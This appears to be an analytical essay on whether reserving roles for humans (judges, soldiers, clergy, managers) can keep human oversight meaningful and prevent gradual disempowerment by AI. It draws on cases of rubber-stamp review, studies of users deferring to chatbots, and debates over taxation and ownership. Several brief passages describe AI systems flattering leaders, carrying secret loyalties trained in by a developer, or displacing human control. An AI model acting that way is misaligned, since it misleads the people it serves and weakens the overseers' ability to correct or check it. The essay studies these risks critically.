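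The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is less direct evidence that militaries will give up human control over targets than its name suggests. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in September 2026, he said that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that could adapt quickly, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. An internal memo of 30 November plans for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 under a four-star commander. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Rivalry is clearly speeding up the purchase of drones, but a person can fly a drone and choose its targets from far away, and nothing in the announcement or the stated mission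 removes human control over targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, which makes it easy to count every drone as one.

There is less support for the prediction that rivalry erodes human-only norms fastest. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to choose targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but no army has deployed them widely, after more than a decade of talks and fears. Utah, with no foreign rival, let a chatbot renew prescriptions within a few years of such chatbots becoming available. The United States also never had a legal ban on autonomous weapons for rivalry to erode. So far, rivalry seems to have done more to prevent a binding human-only norm from forming than to destroy an existing one.

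Political office faces much less competitive pressure. A country loses no territory or trade when its neighbour appoints an AI minister, at least until machines govern so well that investors and skilled workers move to the neighbour. Rama presented Albania's new procurement system as a model for Europe while his country was trying to join the European Union. Governments that compete for prestige in this way have a reason to announce AI ministers, but they can get attention without giving the machines any power.

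Military rivals sometimes both keep humans in control of a weapon, and nuclear weapons are the strongest example. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Each side has reason to fear that a faulty machine on the other side might start a war, so each is safer if both keep a person in charge. Rivalry is more likely to erode human control of drones, because the side that drops human approval first may gain a military advantage, and its rival can't easily check whether a person approved each strike.

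## Roles held by humans but decided by machines

An army's proof that a person approved every strike would not show that the person decided anything. An operator with four seconds per target may simply press "yes" each time. In that case the machine in effect decides, and the operator's role is nominal. One can test for this by asking whether the operator would also have approved a different target if the machine had picked it.

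### Four tests

Nobody can observe what an official would have done with different advice, so anyone who suspects that a role has become nominal has to rely on indirect evidence.

| Test | What suggests a nominal role | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How often the human departs from the machine's advice | Almost never | The advice may almost always be right |
| How long the human spends | Less time than it takes to read the case | Someone can read slowly and still defer |
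| Whether the human could decide without the machine | No, for lack of information, skill or time | Someone who could decide alone may have stopped trying |
| Who gets the blame | The human, for results she could not control | The human may have had a real chance to refuse |

Some regulators already use the first test. European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that, under European and British guidance, a decision may count as solely automated if staff agree with the system too often. But staff could pass this test by overruling good advice. Green adds that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent correction.

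### The Queen and the Prime Minister

Nominal roles are much older than computers. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided government into dignified parts, which win the public's reverence, and efficient parts, which do the governing. Queen Victoria headed the dignified part and the Prime Minister headed the efficient one. The Queen signed many documents that any clerk could have signed. George III used to read one type of these documents until Lord Thurlow told him that it "was nonsense his looking at them, for he could not understand them".

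Bagehot thought the dignified parts of the English constitution were useful because they earned the loyalty that ministers relied on to govern. A judge who merely signs an AI system's sentences might earn similar loyalty for the system, as the experiments on robot courts suggest.

A monarch also kept the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. Bagehot thought a wise monarch could use them to great effect after a long reign, because she would remember what her ministers had forgotten. He expected few such monarchs, since a king who neglects his papers still keeps his throne and income. An official who signs off on a machine's decisions may have as little reason to read the file, and she is unlikely to remember more than the machine has stored.

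The comparison with the Crown fails in one respect. Power passed from the monarch to ministers whom Parliament could dismiss, so the people who made the decisions became easier to remove. When decisions pass from a judge to an AI system, much of the power goes to the people who build and configure it, and the public may have no way to remove them.

### Signing without reading

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, all the rejections took about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours if the doctors had spent five minutes on each.

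At Cigna, a computer compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for that diagnosis. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed the rejection of a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

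Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment, so no patient lost care. The Hospitalist reports that two members have since sued the company in California over the system.

Cigna's software was little more than a list, so the company's doctors were not deferring to a superior intelligence. Their role seems to have become nominal because a proper review could cost as much as the claim itself. Many states already required a company doctor to review such rejections, so California's newer rule that a doctor must make the decision will protect patients only if somebody checks how the doctor makes it.

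Governments often rely on similar rules. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of public algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He concluded that most research shows people can't provide the protection these policies assume.

Some people defer too much to machines. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Others overrule the machine and make worse decisions. American judges have often detained defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. These judges' roles were not nominal, because they made the decisions themselves, but their independence did not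 make the decisions better. Bagehot similarly blamed George III's interference for prolonging the American War.

The remedies that policymakers usually propose have not worked well. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduces excessive deference but does not eliminate it. Some workers do not defer so readily, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

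Green's evidence predates current AI and mostly concerns systems that produce a score or an alert. Language models give advice in fluent prose, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) discusses two experiments with them. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that when people wrote with an opinionated model's help, it shifted the opinions in the finished text. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reported that people readily follow personal advice from AI, but the study found no lasting benefit to well-being.

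Neither experiment tested officials who had a duty to check the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that algorithmic advice had a limited effect on judges, which shows that deference is not automatic. Deference is probably more common where employers do not want to pay for the time that checking takes.

### A human to take the blame

An organisation may keep a human in a nominal role because somebody has to answer for mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

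One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and within five minutes the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft instead of flying by hand. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer. She objects that the pilots kept the same legal responsibility even though they had less control.

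In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined two officers. The officers had not made the decision to use the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

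Operators do not always get the blame for a machine's errors. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The press blamed the computer, perhaps because the accidents became public only after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

These cases weaken the argument that some roles should be reserved for humans because the public needs a person who can answer for a decision. A doctor who signs 50 rejections in ten seconds can lose her licence over them, but that threat protects patients only if it leads her to open the files. If her employer gives her no time to open them, the people who designed the process should answer for the rejections too.

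### What people hand over in private

People can also let AI make decisions in their own lives, where no employer or law requires their signature. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used other Claude models to classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower the user.

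| Category | What the user might do | Conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Come to believe something false | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | Let the AI decide what is right or who is to blame | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | Let the AI make or script personal decisions | About 1 in 6,000 |

The second and third rates come from an unofficial summary of the study, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*. Milder cases were more common. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

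Some users nearly made their own role in a relationship nominal. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, they asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, and it supplied the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. They apparently sent the messages with little or no change. Some people who had sent such messages regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

To study trends, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. They could not identify the cause. New models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average, so training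 models on such ratings might encourage the pattern.

Sharma and colleagues found less evidence of actual harm than of the potential for harm shown in the table. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell Claude. The classifiers also made mistakes, such as flagging some users for treating the AI as a master when those users had told the AI to call them "Master". Other companies' assistants may have quite different rates.

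### Following good advice

People can defer to better advice without giving up authority. A patient who takes the pills her doctor recommends still has authority over her treatment, since she can refuse them or ask another doctor. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish deference from disempowerment. In their view, a doctor could disempower a patient because he controls her prescriptions and much of what she knows about her illness. Whether he does depends on whether he acts in what she considers her best interest. They also think people can lose a skill without losing power, as when satellite navigation replaces steering by the stars.

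A person who accepts a machine's recommendation does not necessarily give up the decision. Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted, and few people think this means the clerks run the courts.

But the reply holds only if the human can refuse in practice. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, so a doctor who read the files would have fallen behind. The pilots of Flight 447 had full authority to fly the plane by hand but too little practice at it.

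The comparison with a patient also works better for private decisions than for public office. A patient who follows advice accepts a risk to her own body, while a judge who follows it decides somebody else's freedom. The defendant never agreed to rely on the machine, and if he is legally entitled to a judge's decision, he can reasonably expect the judge to make that decision herself.

### A judge who accepts 99% of drafts

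Suppose a judge sentences 1,000 people a year using an AI system that drafts each decision. She accepts 990 drafts and rewrites 10. Unknown to her, 12 of the 1,000 drafts contain a serious mistake.

She may accept so many drafts because they are good. In that scenario, she spends half an hour on each case, reaches her own view before opening the draft, and rewrites the draft if it differs seriously from her view. She catches 10 of the 12 mistakes this way. Alternatively, she may have stopped checking, in which case she gives each draft a minute and rewrites 10 at random so that her record looks independent.

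| | She checks | She only signs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts accepted | 99% | 99% |
| Hours spent reviewing in a year | 500 | 17 |
| Mistakes caught, out of 12 | 10 | 0.12 on average |
| Drafts accepted if mistakes rise to 120 | 90% | 99% |

The acceptance rate alone can't show whether the judge checks the drafts or only signs them, unless the drafts get worse. Rather than wait for that, a court could slip 12 drafts with deliberate mistakes into her pile and withdraw them before they took effect. She should catch about ten if she checks, and probably none if she only signs. The court could also require her to record a provisional sentence before she sees the draft. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to decide first.

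Better AI makes careful checking harder to justify. The judge who checks currently spends 50 hours for each mistake she catches. If the system made a tenth as many mistakes, she would spend 500 hours a year to catch about one, and a court with a backlog would be tempted to give her less time. If she is there only for accuracy, the court could reasonably have her check a sample instead. But if each defendant is entitled to have a person consider his case, she has to read all 1,000 files, even in a year when she changes nothing.

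## Whether reserved roles can prevent gradual disempowerment

A judge who reads all 1,000 files protects the defendants before her. Reserved roles might also protect people in general by keeping them influential in societies that machines could otherwise run without them. Whether the roles can do this depends on why institutions serve people now.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them openly by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people's work, which restrains them even when nobody is voting. A government that lets its schools and hospitals decay will run short of engineers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does the engineers' and soldiers' work and generates the tax revenue, the decay harms the government much less.

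Humans have also had to make and pass on all culture so far, from songs to political ideas, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out. Machines could keep spreading such an idea however much it harmed people.

Losses in one area also cause losses in the others. People without wages have less money for campaigns and newspapers, so laws may come to favour the owners of the machines and reduce people's incomes further. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power.

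Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people earn 60% of a country's income, and the economy then grows thirtyfold while their income doubles. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen to 4%, so they have much less say in what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer get what they need. If machines' demand for land and energy quadrupled the price of food and heating, people could afford only half as much of them as before the growth.

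*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the authority back. Handing decisions to machines permanently disempowers people only if they also lose that ability.

The closest existing parallel to gradual disempowerment is a state that lives on oil income. Its government can fund itself without taxing its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen to them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and write that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have little political say, so those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

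Norway also earns a great deal from oil but remains a democracy. It was one before it found the oil, and it continues to tax its workers. This suggests strong institutions can survive a new source of income if they are in place first. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed hardly anyone.

### Being needed

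The case for using reserved roles to prevent this has five premises:

1. People have influence because institutions need them.
2. Human-only norms keep institutions in need of people.
3. The reserved roles involve weighty decisions.
4. The people who hold the roles really decide.
5. The norms survive competition.

The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that being needed gives people a veto, because they can withdraw their contribution to a political order. New York's lift operators had some of this power while offices could not open without them. But being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to contribute. Enslaved people in the American South were indispensable to the plantations and had almost no political influence, because their owners used force to keep them working.

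People can also have influence without being needed. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, one commenter asks why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Another commenter replies that workers care about relatives who can't work, but that societies have also used eugenics and genocide against people they considered a burden. Most workers also expect to become pensioners. The treatment of pensioners is therefore weak evidence about a society that needs nobody's work.

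Reserving a role for humans may not make them necessary, because a legislature can remove a need that exists only in law. Building owners could not replace striking lift operators until they had installed automatic lifts. By contrast, if judges went on strike in a country with an AI system capable of sentencing, the legislature could change the law and let the system take over the next day.

The need for humans is more secure when people would reject a machine's work even if the law allowed it. A bishop could not use software to break a priests' strike, because believers would consider its sacraments invalid. Human judges are probably less secure, since people in experiments found an algorithm's decisions only slightly less fair than a judge's. Still, changing a law takes time and votes, and New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol shows how long a few well-placed opponents can delay a change.

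### Protected roles and powerful roles

Even reserving 40% of jobs for humans, Gates's upper limit, would not guarantee them much influence, because those jobs may involve few important decisions. Few of the roles that people most want to keep human carry power over states and firms.

| Role | Moral feeling against machines | Power over states and firms | What keeps a human in it |
|---|---|---|---|
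| Clergy | Very strong | Usually little | Religious law |
| Childcare workers | Very strong | Little | Custom, staffing rules |
| Judges | Strong | Considerable | Constitutions and statutes |
| Soldiers | Strong against machines that choose whom to kill | Great | Military policy, which governments can rewrite |
| Senior officials | Mixed | Great | Rules on who may hold office |
| Managers | Little sign of it | Great within firms | Very little, since company law mainly covers directors |
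| Investors | Little sign of it | Great | Property law, though owners may let software decide |

Clergy have sometimes influenced governments. Black churches helped to organise the American civil rights movement, and the Catholic Church supported the opposition to communist rule in Poland. Their influence came largely from their congregations, whose members could boycott buses or stop work in shipyards. If nobody needed those members' labour or spending, the clergy would have less bargaining power.

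Childcare workers' bargaining power also depends on the economic importance of the parents they serve. A nursery strike hurts employers today because parents have to stay home from work. If machines did the parents' jobs, the same strike would inconvenience families but not hurt employers. A society could therefore staff every nursery with humans, and those workers could still lose most of their bargaining power.

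Legislators can partly remedy this mismatch by reserving roles that the public has no strong feelings about. For instance, a law could require large companies to employ human managers. But few people would defend the law passionately, and the companies would have a constant incentive to weaken it.

### Real decisions under competition

A powerful role does not protect human influence if it becomes nominal, as the claims reviewer's role apparently did at Cigna. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, expects elections to continue while representatives merely approve what machines recommend. Each decision people leave to a machine makes them a little less able to judge the next one. Sahoo therefore proposes reserving some high-impact decisions for human deliberation, even if machines would decide better, so that people keep the ability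 to govern.

In Sahoo's simulation, people permanently lose this ability within 15 to 20 years. Milder safeguards, such as ways to contest a machine's decision, delay the loss to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures come from his model's assumptions, not from data. His own proposal also faces the pressure he describes, because an institution that sees deliberation as a waste of time will want to cut the decisions reserved for humans too.

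Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that people should want to keep making decisions themselves once AI systems are far more capable than they are. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he compares humans in that position to a ten-year-old making big decisions. He thinks refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what the people it serves want.

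People could accept much of this and still reserve for humans the decisions about delegation: who may change a system's goals, replace it or switch it off. A city could let software run its buses and draft its budget while elected councillors vote each year on whether to keep it. The vote would mean little unless the city could manage without the software long enough to find a replacement. These roles are far fewer than Gates has in mind, but they include the ones that would let people reverse a mistake.

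Competition puts the most pressure on the roles with the most power. Suppose two firms each have half a market. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other waits for human managers to approve its decisions and grows by 5%. After 20 years the firm with human managers has 28% of the market, and after 50 years it has 9%. Its managers still make real decisions, and nobody has broken the norm, but those decisions cover a shrinking share of the economy.

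A government could require both firms to have human managers, but the country might then fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues regard mandatory human oversight as mostly a stopgap for this reason. Clergy and childcare workers face much less of this competitive pressure, so their roles should last longer but do less to preserve human influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that forecasts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In the past, he argues, people have organised against technologies, fought over them and changed their course. Human-only norms are an example of such resistance. His argument is a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that the resistance would win, and he expects major social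 conflict along the way.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Rulers need soldiers and police, who can disobey. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state with automated security forces would lose this restraint on its rulers.

Refusing orders works only if many people refuse. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more. A ruler who has 10,000 soldiers and needs 1,000 can survive the refusal of 9,000. If 50 technicians could run machines that did the work of those 1,000 soldiers, he would need only 50 loyal people, and he could choose them carefully.

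To prevent gradual disempowerment, the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs matters more than whether a human is involved. One commander can satisfy the Pentagon's rule on human judgment. Having that commander may be enough to hold someone responsible for an attack, but it leaves no ordinary soldiers who could refuse to carry it out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of human control until they have already given up authority. One way to notice these losses would be to regularly estimate how many people would have to cooperate before the government could use force against a large crowd at home.

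AI systems could perhaps refuse illegitimate orders in place of humans. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* similarly recommends that developers set rules against AI systems helping with coups.

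Such refusal could be more reliable than a soldier's, since a machine can't be threatened with a court martial. But soldiers each decide for themselves, while copies of a model will probably all refuse or all obey, so whoever controls the training could remove the check everywhere at once. Forethought warns that a chief executive might give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else could detect. Lawfare adds that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. A government could also demand a version without the refusals, or buy from a less scrupulous supplier.

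Human soldiers are an imperfect safeguard too, since they have carried out many coups and massacres. The case for keeping them is that an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through many people, any of whom may refuse because they have a relative in the crowd.

### Culture that machines make

Norms that reserve roles for humans are part of culture, so AI systems that produce most of what people read and watch could change those norms. Companies that sell AI carers would have good reason to pay for films that show AI carers as kind, just as the lift industry advertised automatic lifts with pictures of children pressing the buttons.

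Davidson doubts that this would go very far. He argues that as long as humans have most of the money, they will decide what sells, and that people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly and lose influence. Someone who appears to be Kulveit replies that culture shapes what consumers want, and gives the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have little money but influence American political debate.

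Another participant compares AI-made culture to the court of Louis XVI, whose members read Voltaire although he mocked people like them. Witty writers were scarce, and few of the wittiest defended the aristocracy. AI could make witty writing plentiful. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, theirs might be as entertaining as everyone else's, and readers could then choose the side they preferred.

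This makes people less likely to hear only one side, but norms that rest on the belief that machines can't care remain more exposed than those that rest on wanting children to grow up among people. Jedlička also mentions that people become attached to machines and that they resist when they feel someone is taking away their freedom. These reactions could have opposite effects. An obvious campaign for AI carers might strengthen the norm against them, while years of pleasant conversation with a chatbot might weaken that norm without any campaign.

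### Ownership, votes and aligned AI

Davidson thinks people could keep their influence without jobs. If humans own the machines that do all the work, the income still goes to humans. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Aligned AI could invest people's money, represent their political interests and warn them before they gave up too much control.

He accepts that wealth and power could become extremely concentrated, but he sees little reason to think that the few people at the top would also lose control, because they would have truthful AI advisers and be few enough to reach an agreement. His rough guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He based these notes on a couple of days' work.

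Defenders of the thesis reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. They point to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects Britain's taxes in the name of a king who has little say over how much it collects or where the money goes. Machines might likewise earn money in the name of owners who no longer controlled it. A critic answers that English kings lost their power conspicuously, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example therefore shows that owners can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but not that the loss will go unnoticed.

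Davidson asks why people would become more dependent on the state when they already depend on it completely. One answer he received is that wages give people something to fall back on. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing. A state that needs its workers also has a reason to protect them that would not apply to idle shareholders.

People can vote without having a job, but their votes matter only if someone honours the result. In Belarus in 2020, huge crowds protested against a disputed presidential election and workers at some large state factories went on strike. Alexander Lukashenko remained president with the support of the security forces, whose loyalty mattered more than the workers' economic contribution.

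Good advice may not help people who don't want to hear it. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI that serves people's foolish preferences will not make them wise. For example, a leader who wants flattery may get an aligned AI that flatters them. One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that a leader might knowingly agree to let AI take over in a century in return for wealth and power until then, and that rivals might have to make the same bargain to keep up.

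If Davidson is right, reserved roles still matter, but for a different reason. The danger would be that a few people use machines to rule everyone else. Keeping humans in nurseries and churches would do little to stop them, but independent human judges and soldiers who can refuse orders might do a great deal.

### An elite of office-holders

Reserved offices could create a small elite. Suppose a country of 50 million adults reserves 50,000 powerful posts for humans, and machines do most other work. If each person holds a post for 25 years, only 100,000 people, or 0.2% of the adults, will hold one over half a century. They would have influence and a salary that almost nobody else could earn, and a strong incentive to pass the posts to their children.

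Matthew Barnett, who has since co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, questions whether human influence is worth preserving. Replying to Kulveit's (2025) forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment*, he compares the decline of humans to that of the aristocracy, which lost influence through the industrial revolution, a loss few people now regret. But former aristocrats could vote, work and own property in the new society, while people who lost influence to machines might have no comparable place.

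One way to avoid creating an elite is to choose office-holders by lot for short terms, as courts choose jurors. If each of the 50,000 posts changed hands every year, up to 2.5 million people, or 5% of the adults, would hold one over the same half-century. But a newcomer with a one-year term would depend more on the machine's advice than a judge with 25 years' experience would. Choosing by lot is therefore better suited to decisions that ordinary people can make after hearing both sides, such as whether to renew an AI system's authority, than to decisions that need long training.

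### Taxes and shares

Taxes on AI and wider ownership would reach far more people than reserved posts could.

| Measure | What people get | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved roles | A say in particular decisions, and wages for those who hold the roles | Norms that survive competition |
| Taxes on AI | Benefits and public services | A government that still chooses to share the money |
| Wider ownership | Income, and perhaps votes at shareholder meetings | Courts and police that protect ownership |

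Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the tokens that AI models process. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed consumers $1 million for tokens would owe $100,000. The country where people use the model would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies or data centres would also benefit. Cloud companies, which run the models, would check the token counts, since AI companies could otherwise under-report them.

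Such a tax would replace some of the revenue that governments lose when people stop earning wages, but it could also make a country more like an oil state. A government funded by token taxes would no longer depend on its citizens' work for revenue. Irwin and colleagues recognise this danger and want governments to pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to care about citizens. An early law would help only if later governments found it hard to repeal the law or spend the money on themselves.

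Davidson suggests taxing AI to give everyone money that they must invest, and letting them spend only the returns. With $100,000 each and a return of 5% after inflation, people would receive $5,000 a year without a new government decision each time. As a partial test of this idea, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil income. The dividend is very popular, but the governor cut it by about half during a budget crisis in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A government might find it harder to take money from individual accounts than from a common fund, but it could still tax or seize the accounts.

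Each measure against gradual disempowerment can look sufficient to someone who assumes another institution will protect it. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* calls this a shell game. An economist, for example, may trust the state to share the wealth, while a political scientist trusts wealthy citizens to control the state. Supporters of reserved roles do the same if they simply trust culture to preserve those roles.

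The measures would be stronger together. People with an income of their own can pay for newspapers, lawsuits and campaigns to defend human judges. If the government seized their shares, they would need a judge willing to rule against it, officials willing to return the shares and police unwilling to arrest the judge. Childcare may be worth reserving for the sake of children, but reserving it would not give people this protection.
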